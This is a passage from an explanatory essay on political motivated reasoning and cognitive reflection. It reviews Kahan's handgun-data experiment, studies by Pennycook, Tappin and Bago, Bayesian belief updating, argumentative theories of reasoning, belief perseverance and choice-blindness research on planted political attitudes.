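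Kahan and colleagues limit this argument to factual questions that have become badges of group identity, and they say very few do. Americans aren't divided by party over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example. On questions like that, the researchers expect better reasoners to use their ability to get closer to the truth.

The argument also applies better to a voter than to a fact-checker. If a fact-checker marks a false claim as true, her newspaper may have to print a correction, so she has a reason to avoid mistakes. It is unclear how much this protects her from motivated reasoning. Scientists also have reputations to lose, yet Kahan writes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers have found even expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked the conclusion, at least some of the time.

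### Skin cream and handguns

To test the argument, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a problem that most people get wrong. In one version, a city government is deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers have counted how many cities with and without such a ban saw crime fall, and how many saw it rise, over the following year. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reused the task and give its numbers. With one of the two possible arrangements of the headings, the table looks like this (participants did not see the last column):

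| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Most people start from 223, the number in the top left. It is much larger than 75, so crime fell in most of the cities with a ban. It is also larger than 107, so crime fell in more cities with a ban than without one. Either comparison suggests that the ban works.

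Both comparisons are mistakes. The first leaves out the cities without a ban, where crime might have fallen anyway. The second doesn't account for the number of cities in each group, 298 with a ban and 128 without. The right comparison is between the shares of each group in which crime fell. With a ban, the share is 223 ÷ (223 + 75), or 74.8 per cent. Without one, it is 107 ÷ (107 + 21), or 83.6 per cent. On these figures, crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban.

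The researchers could reverse the answer by swapping the column headings and leaving the numbers in place. Crime then *rose* in 74.8 per cent of the cities with a ban and 83.6 per cent of those without. The tempting answer was now that bans increase crime, and the correct answer was that they reduce it.

With the headings as printed above, a conservative Republican who dislikes gun control will welcome the correct answer, and a liberal Democrat will prefer the tempting mistake. Swapping the headings reverses these preferences without changing the arithmetic. In two other versions, the same numbers described patients whose rash got better or worse with or without a new skin cream, a topic on which neither party has a position. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

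### What numerate partisans got right

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer. This was worse than chance because the researchers had picked numbers for which both shortcuts fail. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin-cream problem. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75 per cent got it right, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. But when the same numbers were about handguns, only 57 per cent of this group got the answer right.

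The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the partisan gap on the handgun problem, which is how much more likely partisans who would welcome the correct answer were to find it than partisans who would not. The gap was 25 percentage points (give or take 10) among people with low numeracy and 45 points (give or take 14) among people with high numeracy. The gap was about 20 points wider among the highly numerate, but that figure has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

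Kahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that everyone sees the tempting answer first, but people check it only when it threatens their side. If the answer suits a person's side, she accepts it without using her skill with numbers. If it doesn't, she looks for a mistake, and she is more likely to find it if she is numerate.

When the correct answer favored their party's position, highly numerate Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate Republicans, and the gap among Democrats was 32 points. Kahan and colleagues therefore reject the simpler explanation that people just chose their party's answer and ignored the numbers. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as highly numerate ones in these cases.

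On this explanation, the fact-checker is in the same position as a numerate Democrat reading the table above. The chart seems to show what she hoped to see, so she has no reason to look for a mistake, even with ten more minutes.

High numeracy helped partisans a lot when the correct answer was welcome. When it was unwelcome, high numeracy made little difference, with an estimated improvement of 3 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats. Highly numerate Republicans and Democrats were therefore more accurate overall, but also further apart from each other. The margins of error on the 3- and 11-point estimates were 16 and 20 points, so numeracy may have helped a fair amount even with unwelcome answers.

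The researchers also inferred from people's answers who had checked and who had not, without observing the process. High scorers may have differed from low scorers in other ways too. The inference is plausible, partly because Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with. A direct test would need to record how long people spend on welcome and unwelcome tables, or make them keep reasoning after they have found an answer they like.

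Kahan and colleagues were surprised that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. They suggest that many people on both sides already expected such a ban to fail. If so, expectations as well as loyalties affected the answers, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. For example, Yu and Opfer found the effect when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

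### Judging the Cognitive Reflection Test itself

Numeracy tests measure skill as well as the habit of checking, although the scale that Kahan and colleagues used included all three of Frederick's CRT problems. *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013), an earlier experiment by Kahan, used the CRT alone. Participants took the test and then judged whether it was a good measure of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Before judging it, some read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that people who doubt climate change do.

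Partisans judged the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) more favorably when the results flattered their own side, and this tendency was stronger among those who had scored high on it. Kahan reports on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project (2013) that CRT scores had no meaningful correlation with left-right outlook. Low scorers were therefore not concentrated in one party, which might otherwise have explained the pattern.

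He and his colleagues explain this result slightly differently from the handgun problem. A report about who does well on a psychological test does not look political at first glance, so someone who skims it may not notice that it makes her side look closed-minded. A more reflective person is more likely to notice this and start looking for objections.

This seems to conflict with the studies of news headlines, in which high CRT scorers were more skeptical of falsehoods, including many that favored their own side. The results may differ because invented news stories often sound unlikely, whereas Kahan's participants had almost no evidence for judging whether three or so word problems measure open-mindedness. Careful people have more room to prefer the answer that suits them when they can't work out the right one.

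### Are educated people more divided about science?

Surveys have found a similar pattern. In 2012, Kahan and other colleagues reported that more numerate Democrats were more concerned about climate change than less numerate ones, while more numerate Republicans were less concerned. In 2017, Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided over stem cell research, evolution and the big bang. These surveys can't establish that skill causes the division, since educated people may also know better what their side is supposed to think.

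In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) complained that researchers kept studying the same few subjects. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 topics that a separate group had judged politically divisive, including nuclear power, vaccines, homeopathy and the gender pay gap. Yet on most of these topics, Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers.

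Pennycook and his co-authors measured cognitive sophistication by combining the CRT, a questionnaire about changing one's mind in response to evidence, and Pennycook's test with randomly generated sentences. They then made 68 comparisons between sophistication and belief, one for each topic and party in each sample. More sophisticated people were more likely to hold the scientific view in 40 comparisons and less likely in only six. The other 22 showed no clear relation.

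Sophistication correlated with belief in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans on only three topics, global warming, evolution and the big bang, and only in the larger sample. Earlier researchers had chosen much the same topics. In the larger sample, the correlation for global warming was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans, while the correlation for the safety of vaccines was 0.46 among Democrats and 0.48 among Republicans.

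Pennycook and colleagues conclude that basic scientific knowledge, such as knowing that antibiotics don't kill viruses, predicts people's beliefs about science more consistently than anything else they measured. Knowledge predicted beliefs better than politics did on most topics, but politics was the better predictor on the four where the scientific position is associated with liberals. In the smaller sample, knowledge had no detectable relation to belief in global warming, while party had a strong one (a correlation of −0.45, with Republicans believing less).

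These results seriously weaken the general claim that educated people are more divided about science. They weaken Kahan's own claim less, because he had said that only a few questions become badges of loyalty, and three of the 17 topics fit that description. Pennycook and colleagues also set a demanding test. They looked for topics on which sophistication moves the two parties in opposite directions, but a gap can also widen when sophistication moves only one party, as it did in the handgun experiment. On 12 of the 17 topics, the relation between sophistication and belief did differ by party, usually because sophistication mattered in only one of them.

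They also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 people, and got mixed results. Participants rated their agreement with arguments for and against human-caused climate change on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any special instructions, high CRT scorers showed a much wider gap between their ratings of arguments for their own side and arguments for the other side, as Kahan would expect. In the researchers' model, the gap was 25 points wider in the first experiment and 32 points wider in the second for someone who got every CRT problem right than for someone who got none.

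Other participants were told to view the arguments "through a political lens". If reflective people use their ability to protect their political identity, this should have widened the gap between high and low scorers. Instead, the gap shrank to about 9 and 5 points in the two experiments, although the change in the first was only marginally significant. Pennycook and colleagues take this as evidence against identity-protective cognition. Mentioning politics may instead have put reflective people on guard against bias. The researchers had worried that one sentence in the original instructions might have had this effect, but the result became stronger when they removed it for the second experiment.

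The wider gap among high scorers who received no such instruction still needs explaining. If they weren't trying to stay loyal to their party, they may have been more careful than other people in comparing each argument with what they already believed about the climate.

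## The view that prior beliefs, not group loyalty, explain the pattern

According to the prior-belief account, people want an accurate answer and judge political evidence by comparing it with what they already believe. You do much the same when you doubt a kitchen scale that shows three kilograms for an unopened one-kilogram bag of sugar. The fact-checker already thought that fewer police would mean more burglaries, so she found the chart believable, and she might have done so even if she had no side to defend.

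That belief is probably also why she opposed the cut, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, argue that most experiments on motivated reasoning have this problem. The experimenter changes a piece of information so that it offends one party instead of the other, but the change usually also makes it contradict what members of that party already believed.

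Kahan's experiment on the CRT doesn't separate group loyalty from prior belief. A Democrat who reads that climate skeptics do better on a test of open-mindedness is reading something unflattering about her own side. But if she already thinks climate skeptics are closed-minded, she also has reason to doubt the test, because the result contradicts what she believes. The handgun experiment has the same weakness.

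Kahan agrees that the distinction between group loyalty and prior belief matters. In a passage quoted in *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023), he calls reasoning politically motivated when group membership affects how much weight a person gives to evidence, and confirmation bias when the person's earlier beliefs affect it. Party and belief overlap, but researchers can measure them separately. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53 per cent of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree, while 8 per cent of moderate Democrats said it does not.

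### Disagreement without a motive

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. It shows that two people can see the same evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree.

Suppose that a doubter thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and a believer thinks it has an 80 per cent chance. Both then see a signal that is right two times in three, and it says TRUE. If *p* is the probability a person started with (the prior), her new probability (the posterior) should be

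*p* × 2/3 ÷ [*p* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × 1/3]

Whole numbers make the reason easier to see. Of 30 claims that the doubter finds equally unlikely, she expects 6 to be true and 24 to be false. The signal will read TRUE for 4 of the 6 true claims and, by mistake, for 8 of the 24 false ones. So when she sees TRUE, the chance that the claim is true is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. The believer expects 24 true claims and 6 false ones, and the signal will read TRUE for 16 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. When she sees TRUE, the chance is 16 in 18, or 89 per cent.

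Both have moved towards the evidence by the right amount, but they started 60 points apart and are still 56 points apart. An observer who saw only their final answers might think the doubter was resisting the evidence.

More signals of this kind would eventually bring their beliefs together. After five TRUE signals in a row, the doubter would be at 89 per cent and the believer at 99. But this assumes they agree about how reliable the signals are, and in politics people often disagree about that.

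In a second example, the two people don't know whether their source is reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or just guesses. They consider the two equally likely. The source says TRUE. The doubter expects most such claims to be false, so she reasons that a reliable source would say TRUE only 26 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), while a guesser would say it 50 per cent of the time. She should therefore put the chance that the source is reliable at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or 34 per cent. The believer would expect a reliable source to say TRUE 74 per cent of the time, so she should put that chance at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or 60 per cent.

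They began with the same opinion of the source and now disagree about it, although neither wanted the claim to be true or false. This disagreement also affects what they learn from the source next. If it says TRUE about an unrelated claim that both think is 50 per cent likely to be true, the doubter should raise that to 64 per cent and the believer to 74.

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change affected their views of both climate change and climate scientists.

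The second example also helps explain why people can rate a study as poor and still learn from it. The doubter trusts the source less than before, yet her belief in the original claim should rise from 20 to 37 per cent. Tappin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. These women were more critical of the research than other people, but still substantially raised their estimate of their own risk.

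### Comparing people with the formula

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues compared how people changed their minds with how Bayes' rule required them to. Participants, 501 Americans in one study and 1,004 in another, rated 16 political statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Half the statements favored each party, and half were true. One true statement was that unemployment under Trump had fallen to a 17-year low. One false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar given to the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes.

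After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE. In the first study, the researchers told them that this signal was right two times in three. After going through all 16 statements, participants rated them again, with no reminder of their first ratings or the signals. For example, if someone started at 60 and saw TRUE, the formula gave 75, so a second rating of 80 was 5 points too high.

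People who scored higher on a seven-item CRT ended up closer to the formula. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.20 and −0.18 between CRT score and the size of the error in points. It was weaker still when the researchers measured the error as a ratio (−0.06 and −0.07, the first of which could be chance).

In both studies, high scorers favored signals that suited their party over signals that did not by more than low scorers did, and the difference was statistically significant. This appears to support Kahan, but in the first study low scorers moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, and high scorers were closer to the right answer on both. Tappin and colleagues suspect that careless answering produced the low scorers' pattern. Someone who starts near the top of the scale for a friendly statement and then answers carelessly has more room to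 move down than up.

A separate group went through the same procedure without seeing the signals, and their CRT scores did not predict how close they came to the formula. This suggests that high scorers who saw the signals made better use of them. But they may just have paid more attention to the signals or remembered them better, which is a different skill from weighing awkward evidence fairly.

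In the second study, participants estimated the signals' accuracy themselves, and the researchers put those estimates into the formula. This allowed for people who did not believe the official figure. But if loyalty had distorted someone's estimate, the distortion went into the benchmark and no longer counted as an error. Kahan's theory is about this step, the weight people give to evidence, so the first study is the better test of it.

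Both studies also gave partisans very little to argue against. They could ignore the word TRUE, but they could hardly find fault with the method behind it. Tappin and colleagues point out that the statements in their study also did not concern entrenched issues such as gun control, and that skill might increase bias only on issues like those. Their results show that reflective people are not always more biased in their political judgments, but leave open how these people respond to a real argument on a subject they care about.

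### Measuring beliefs as well as party

The more direct test is to repeat Kahan's kind of experiment and ask people what they already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) did this in three studies, reported in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. Political identity still affected how people judged new information after they controlled for prior beliefs, but they found no evidence that this effect was larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. The effect of prior beliefs did increase with sophistication, fairly consistently.

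Tappin's doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (2018), includes an earlier draft of this work with five studies. In two of them, participants judged whether a short questionnaire was a good test of open-mindedness, after reading either that climate skeptics tended to score higher on it or that believers in climate change did. The researchers also asked participants whether they thought a person who believes in climate change or one who doubts it was more open-minded in general.

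The first of these studies, with 1,215 MTurk participants, did not reproduce Kahan's result. High CRT scorers were no more divided by politics than low scorers, but they were more divided by what they already thought about believers and skeptics. The second study, with 2,060 people from a sample closer to the American population, reproduced it. When the researchers added prior beliefs to the analysis, the extra effect of politics among high scorers shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

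This is weaker support than it may sound. An estimate of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.04 is compatible with no effect and also with an effect as large as the original one. The effect of prior beliefs also shrank, and only just remained significant (p = 0.049). In the first study it appeared mainly among people who thought skeptics were more open-minded, but in the second it appeared mainly among people who thought believers were. The draft therefore shows only that prior beliefs could explain Kahan's result.

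Research on logic puzzles makes the prior-belief explanation more plausible. Tappin describes experiments in which people had to say whether a conclusion followed from two premises, regardless of whether they believed the conclusion (for example, that whales can walk). High CRT scorers did better overall than low scorers, but their performance depended more on whether they believed the conclusion. Beliefs about whales are unrelated to party loyalty, so it seems that reflective people check new information against their beliefs even when loyalty isn't involved.

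Another experiment in the thesis separates what people want from what they expect. Before the 2016 presidential election, many Trump supporters expected Clinton to win, and some Clinton supporters expected Trump to win. The 811 participants in the analysis read about polls that put one candidate ahead, then rated how informative polls are from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.08 when the polls matched their expectation and 4.27 when they did not. It was 4.95 when the polls matched their hopes and 4.41 when they did not. Expectations had the larger effect, but hopes also affected the ratings, so prior beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

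### Time to think about climate arguments

These studies compare more and less reflective people. To find out what deliberation itself does, Bago and colleagues adapted the method of their headline experiments to arguments about climate change. Across two studies, 2,273 Americans read three arguments that humans are dangerously changing the climate and three against. One of the arguments against was that twentieth-century warming is within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. Participants rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100. Some had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, while others could take as long as they liked.

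The researchers also asked participants about their party and their belief in human-caused climate change, to see whether deliberation increased the effect of one more than the other. Time to think greatly increased the effect of prior beliefs on people's ratings (b = −16.2 in the first study and −14.1 in the second) but did not detectably change the effect of party (1.1 and −1.3). The p-values imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points on the party estimates, so the experiments rule out an increase for party as large as the one for belief, but not a modest increase.

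The table shows the number of points that time to think added to people's agreement with the arguments *against* human-caused climate change. The researchers call people "believers" or "deniers" depending on which side of the belief scale's midpoint they fall.

| Group | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| All believers | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
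| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

The last two rows are the most informative. If people deliberate to stay loyal to their party, all Republicans should have become more favorable to these arguments. But those who accepted climate change became less favorable.

Only about 15 per cent of participants were deniers, so on average deliberation made people more skeptical of bad arguments and improved their accuracy. But it also moved believers and deniers about 20 points further apart, and it made deniers more receptive to arguments for their mistaken view. The lazy-thinking account, at least in its simple form, does not predict that.

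Deliberation had no detectable effect on ratings of the arguments *for* human-caused climate change. Bago and colleagues suggest that people had already heard these arguments and did not need time to see how they fitted with their beliefs. The 4,733 participants in a further experiment were more familiar with these arguments than with those against it. Across individual arguments, the less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation increased the influence of prior beliefs (a correlation of −0.64).

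In the first study, people reported their climate beliefs after reading the arguments, which could have altered their answers. In the second, they reported their beliefs beforehand, and the result was much the same. As in the headline experiments, a hurried first answer partly anchored the later, unhurried one, so the main figures compare different groups of people.

### Where the beliefs come from

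The most obvious reply from defenders of the motivated-reasoning account is that group loyalty may have produced the prior beliefs. A Republican may watch a particular news channel because her friends do, and learn from it that the climate has always changed. In the laboratory she then reasons from that belief, so an analysis that controls for it removes part of her party's influence. Similarly, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would miss some of the harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

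The same reply applies to evidence from the pandemic. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* describes an American survey in which more sophisticated people had fewer misperceptions about COVID-19, but this association was weaker among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for which news media people trusted, but a similar difference in how risky people thought the virus was remained. People's trust in the media may come from experience, or it may itself be a form of loyalty.

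Bago and colleagues accept that party may act indirectly in this way. Even so, it matters in practice when loyalty influences judgment. If it does so before people reflect, by shaping what they read and whom they trust, then reflection does not create the bias, and better information could help. If clever people use reflection itself to protect their loyalties, better information will mostly give them more to argue with.

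A second possibility is that people defend their existing beliefs for reasons unrelated to politics, perhaps because it is unpleasant to have been wrong. Bago and colleagues admit that their data can't exclude this. They think it more likely that people were trying to be accurate, partly because deliberation mattered most for unfamiliar arguments, and they would expect people to defend themselves hardest when the arguments were familiar. This reason isn't very convincing, because someone who has heard an argument many times may already have an answer ready and need time only to rebut new ones.

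Using prior beliefs is also not always reasonable. Bayes' rule justifies using what you already know to judge whether a claim is likely to be true, but whether an argument for the claim is circular does not depend on that knowledge. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann gave people good and bad arguments for political claims, including some bad ones that merely restated the claim. People had trouble judging the arguments separately from their own opinion of the claim.

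In the climate experiments, Republicans and Democrats who gave the same answers about climate change still rated the arguments differently, though the evidence for this was borderline in the second study (p = 0.051). This difference could come from party loyalty acting intuitively, before people deliberate. It could also come from prior beliefs the researchers didn't measure, since one or two questions about climate change don't show how much a person trusts scientists.

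### Reasoning well from a planted belief

None of these experiments planted a false belief and then observed what people did with it, so applying their results to manipulation requires an inference. That inference is fairly direct, because Bayes' rule works the same way whether a person's prior came from years of experience or from a misleading chart.

Suppose the fact-checker would have given even odds that burglaries had risen sharply, and the chart raised this to 80 per cent. She then hears from a source that says, correctly, that they had not. As before, she thinks the source equally likely to be 90 per cent accurate or guessing. If she reasons perfectly, her belief should fall to 63 per cent, whereas without the chart it would have fallen to 30. Her estimate of the chance that the source is reliable should also fall, from 50 per cent to 34, whereas without the chart it would have stayed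 at 50. Although she has made no mistake since she misread the chart, she still thinks burglaries probably rose sharply, and she is less likely to believe the next correction.

Ten more minutes with the same information would not help her if she spent them redoing this calculation, because she would get the same answer every time. She would sincerely say that she stood by her verdict, so it would pass the test of reflective endorsement even though somebody had planted it. Independent evidence would help, since enough of it outweighs any prior short of certainty. She could also ask how she came to believe that burglaries had risen so much, go back to the chart and read the axis. She would then have to remove the chart's influence from her belief and from her opinion of the source that contradicted it.

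## The view that reasoning mostly justifies a judgment already made

On this view, people usually judge first, by intuition, and then deliberate mainly to find support for the judgment. The fact-checker would therefore spend her ten minutes building a case for the burglary claim, as the motivated-reasoning account also predicts. But she would do the same for a claim on which she has no side. If a chart had shown library visits doubling after a change in opening hours, and she had marked that true, she would find reasons for it just as readily. She may also defend a judgment she has only just formed, or one that contradicts what she used to think, which the prior-belief account doesn't predict. A manipulator then only has to get her to form a judgment before she starts deliberating.

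A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows the same pattern in a non-political case. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it. Only about 10 per cent of people working alone find the right answer.

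If the rule is changed to "if there is a vowel on one side, there is *not* an even number on the other", people still choose E and 4, which is now correct. They seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that when people reason about their choice, they do so to justify it rather than to check it.

### Reasoning as a tool for persuading others

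Mercier and Sperber think this happens because reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but they can't accept everything they hear because others may mislead them. When listeners won't take a speaker's word for a claim, the speaker can offer reasons, which they can examine before accepting it.

A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for objections to her own claim, so she looks for reasons that support it. A listener has to be more careful, because a bad argument could leave him with a false belief. The theory therefore predicts that people are biased when they produce arguments and more demanding when they evaluate other people's. When two people disagree, each finds the weaknesses that the other has missed. Someone who reasons alone produces one-sided arguments that nobody criticises, so she is likely to become more convinced of what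 she already thought.

Groups do far better than individuals on the card puzzle. Mercier and Sperber report experiments in which about 80 per cent of people got it right after discussing it. Transcripts show that most of them gave up a wrong answer only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to the cleverest person. Paying people for right answers mostly doesn't improve their reasoning, which is a problem for the idea that they are merely lazy.

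Unlike many political questions, though, the card puzzle has an answer that one person can prove to another. The theory also predicts that discussion will make a group more extreme if everyone in it already agrees, because members hear new reasons for their shared view and nobody challenges those reasons.

In his reply, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he thinks it now also helps with reflective thinking and important decisions. The headline experiments support his view, since people who had nobody to argue with still believed fewer false headlines when they had time to think. Mercier and Sperber do not deny that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, only that this is its main function.

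### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

If people are lenient with an argument because it is theirs, they should be harsher when they think somebody else wrote it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this by tricking people into evaluating their own arguments as somebody else's. In the first of two experiments, 237 people solved five logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answers.

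On one problem, the researchers misled participants about which answer they had given and presented each person's real answer and argument as another participant's. About half later said they had noticed the switch. Of those who had not, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66 per cent) than when it supported the right one (41 per cent).

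In the second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer. The researchers then reminded them of it, asked them to argue for it, and let them change it. Only 23 of 164 did, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13 per cent) as a wrong one (17 per cent). When the researchers presented participants' own arguments as someone else's, 58 per cent of those who didn't notice rejected them, and again they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones.

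In the first experiment, the trick also raised the share of right answers from 41 to 62 per cent among people who missed it. This is weak evidence that they reasoned better, because the researchers had told everyone who was wrong that they had given the right answer, so 59 per cent would have been right if they had all kept the answer they thought was theirs. The better evidence is that people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Even this doesn't show that they were more careful because they thought the argument was someone else's. The "other participant" also disagreed with the answer they believed they had given, and that alone may have made them more careful.

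The second experiment seems to conflict with the studies of news headlines, in which a second, slower answer was more accurate. This may be because Bago and colleagues only asked people to judge the headline again, whereas Trouche and colleagues asked them to argue for their first answer. An editor who asks a fact-checker to look at a claim again may get a different result from one who asks her to write down why it is true.

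### Thinking without new information

People's views can also become more extreme without anyone asking them for an argument. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues began experiments on what they called mere thought. In one that Mercier and Sperber describe, participants listened to a recording of either a very pleasant or a very unpleasant person. Some then thought about the person while others did something distracting. Thinking about the pleasant person made participants like that person more, and thinking about the unpleasant one made them more hostile.

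Tesser's explanation, as Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) summarise it, is that when people think about something, they bring their ideas about it into line with their overall opinion of it. Someone who dislikes a speaker may remember an ambiguous joke and decide that it was a sneer. More time lets people do more of this, and later experiments found that the effect grew with the time they spent thinking. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, add that how people judge their own thoughts also matters. When they let people think for up to 300 seconds instead of 60, people's opinions became more extreme and they held them more confidently.

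Other experiments found that the effect occurred only when people knew enough about the subject to reason about it, and that it was much smaller when the thing they were judging was in front of them. The fact-checker might therefore do better to spend her ten minutes looking at the chart than thinking about burglaries. Most of this research also concerns likes and dislikes, which have no right answer, so it shows that thought can strengthen an opinion but not that it makes people less accurate.

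Careful thought may also entrench an opinion, according to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. In this model, attitudes last longer and are harder to change when people form them by thinking through the arguments (elaboration) than when people rely on simpler cues, such as how expert the speaker seems.

Elaboration also helps people reject bad arguments. In one of Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, students considered a proposal for a compulsory exam. Those whom the exam would affect had a reason to think about it, and strong arguments influenced them much more than weak ones. But people also hold more firmly to what they accept after careful thought. If the fact-checker thinks hard about a misleading chart and still believes it, her editor may find it harder to change her mind than if she had only glanced at it.

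### Explaining something that turns out to be false

Suppose the editor now tells the fact-checker that the chart was misleading. The fact-checker can no longer use the chart as evidence, but she still has the theory of policing she came up with to explain it, and that theory implies that burglaries went up.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explanations persist after the evidence for them is gone. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and the choices each had made in a series of dilemmas. Half the students read that the successful firefighter took more risks, and the other half read that the successful one was more cautious. Some students then explained in writing why risk-taking or caution would make someone better at the job.

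The researchers told most of the students, including all those who had written explanations, that both cases were invented and that other people had been shown the opposite pattern. All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table shows the average prediction for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points. A positive number means the students thought good firefighters take more risks.

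| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious one succeed | Distance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no correction | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| No explanation, then correction | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Explanation, then correction | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Only the invented cases separated the groups, so the correction should have removed the whole difference between them. It removed more than half of the difference among students who had not written an explanation, but students who had written one remained nearly as far apart as those who received no correction.

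The students found either pattern easy to explain. Some wrote about a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Others wrote about a careful firefighter who weighs the dangers while a colleague rushes in. Both stories are plausible, and neither depends on the invented cases. Anderson and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to keep a belief because you have a plausible explanation for it, since the cases may have led you to notice a real cause. But risk-taking can't make firefighters both better and worse, so at least one of the groups was wrong to be so confident.

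Each condition had only ten students, and on one of the three measures the effect of explaining was too small to distinguish from chance. Beliefs also partly survived the correction when nobody had asked for an explanation, so explaining makes the problem worse but isn't the only cause. Anderson and New later suggested, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, that what people believe may depend on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. Writing an argument down tends to make it easier to recall.

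### Defending an answer one never gave

Anderson and colleagues corrected their students after misleading them, which a manipulator won't do. In a test closer to manipulation, researchers would leave people misled and see how thinking affects their judgment. Research on choice blindness does this by giving people false information about their own choices.

*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes how this research began. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means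 sincerely giving reasons that can't be the real ones. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they would notice if somebody switched their choice, and almost everyone said yes.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) used the same idea to test whether arguing for a planted opinion makes it last. Its two nearly identical experiments had 140 and 232 participants, most of them young adults around Lund University in Sweden. Participants used a tablet to mark, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the state should take schools back from local councils.

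The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to disagree. Everyone read the statements aloud and said what their answers meant. Half of the participants also explained why they held each view. The experimenter did not argue with participants, who could change any answer by pressing a button. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

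Participants corrected 48 per cent of the reversed answers in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second, and accepted the rest as their own. The table shows how far their opinions then moved from their original answer towards the reversed one, in points out of 100, based on the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the reversal and acknowledged it | 20 | 10 |
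| Accepted the reversal and argued for it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the reversal (either group) | 3 to 4 | about 2 |

Participants' answers to the statements that the researchers had left alone hardly changed. When people accepted a reversal, they were still on the other side of the issue a week later in 41 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. For unaltered answers, they had switched sides in 12 and 17 per cent of cases. During that week, nobody had repeated the false answer or given them any reason to believe it.

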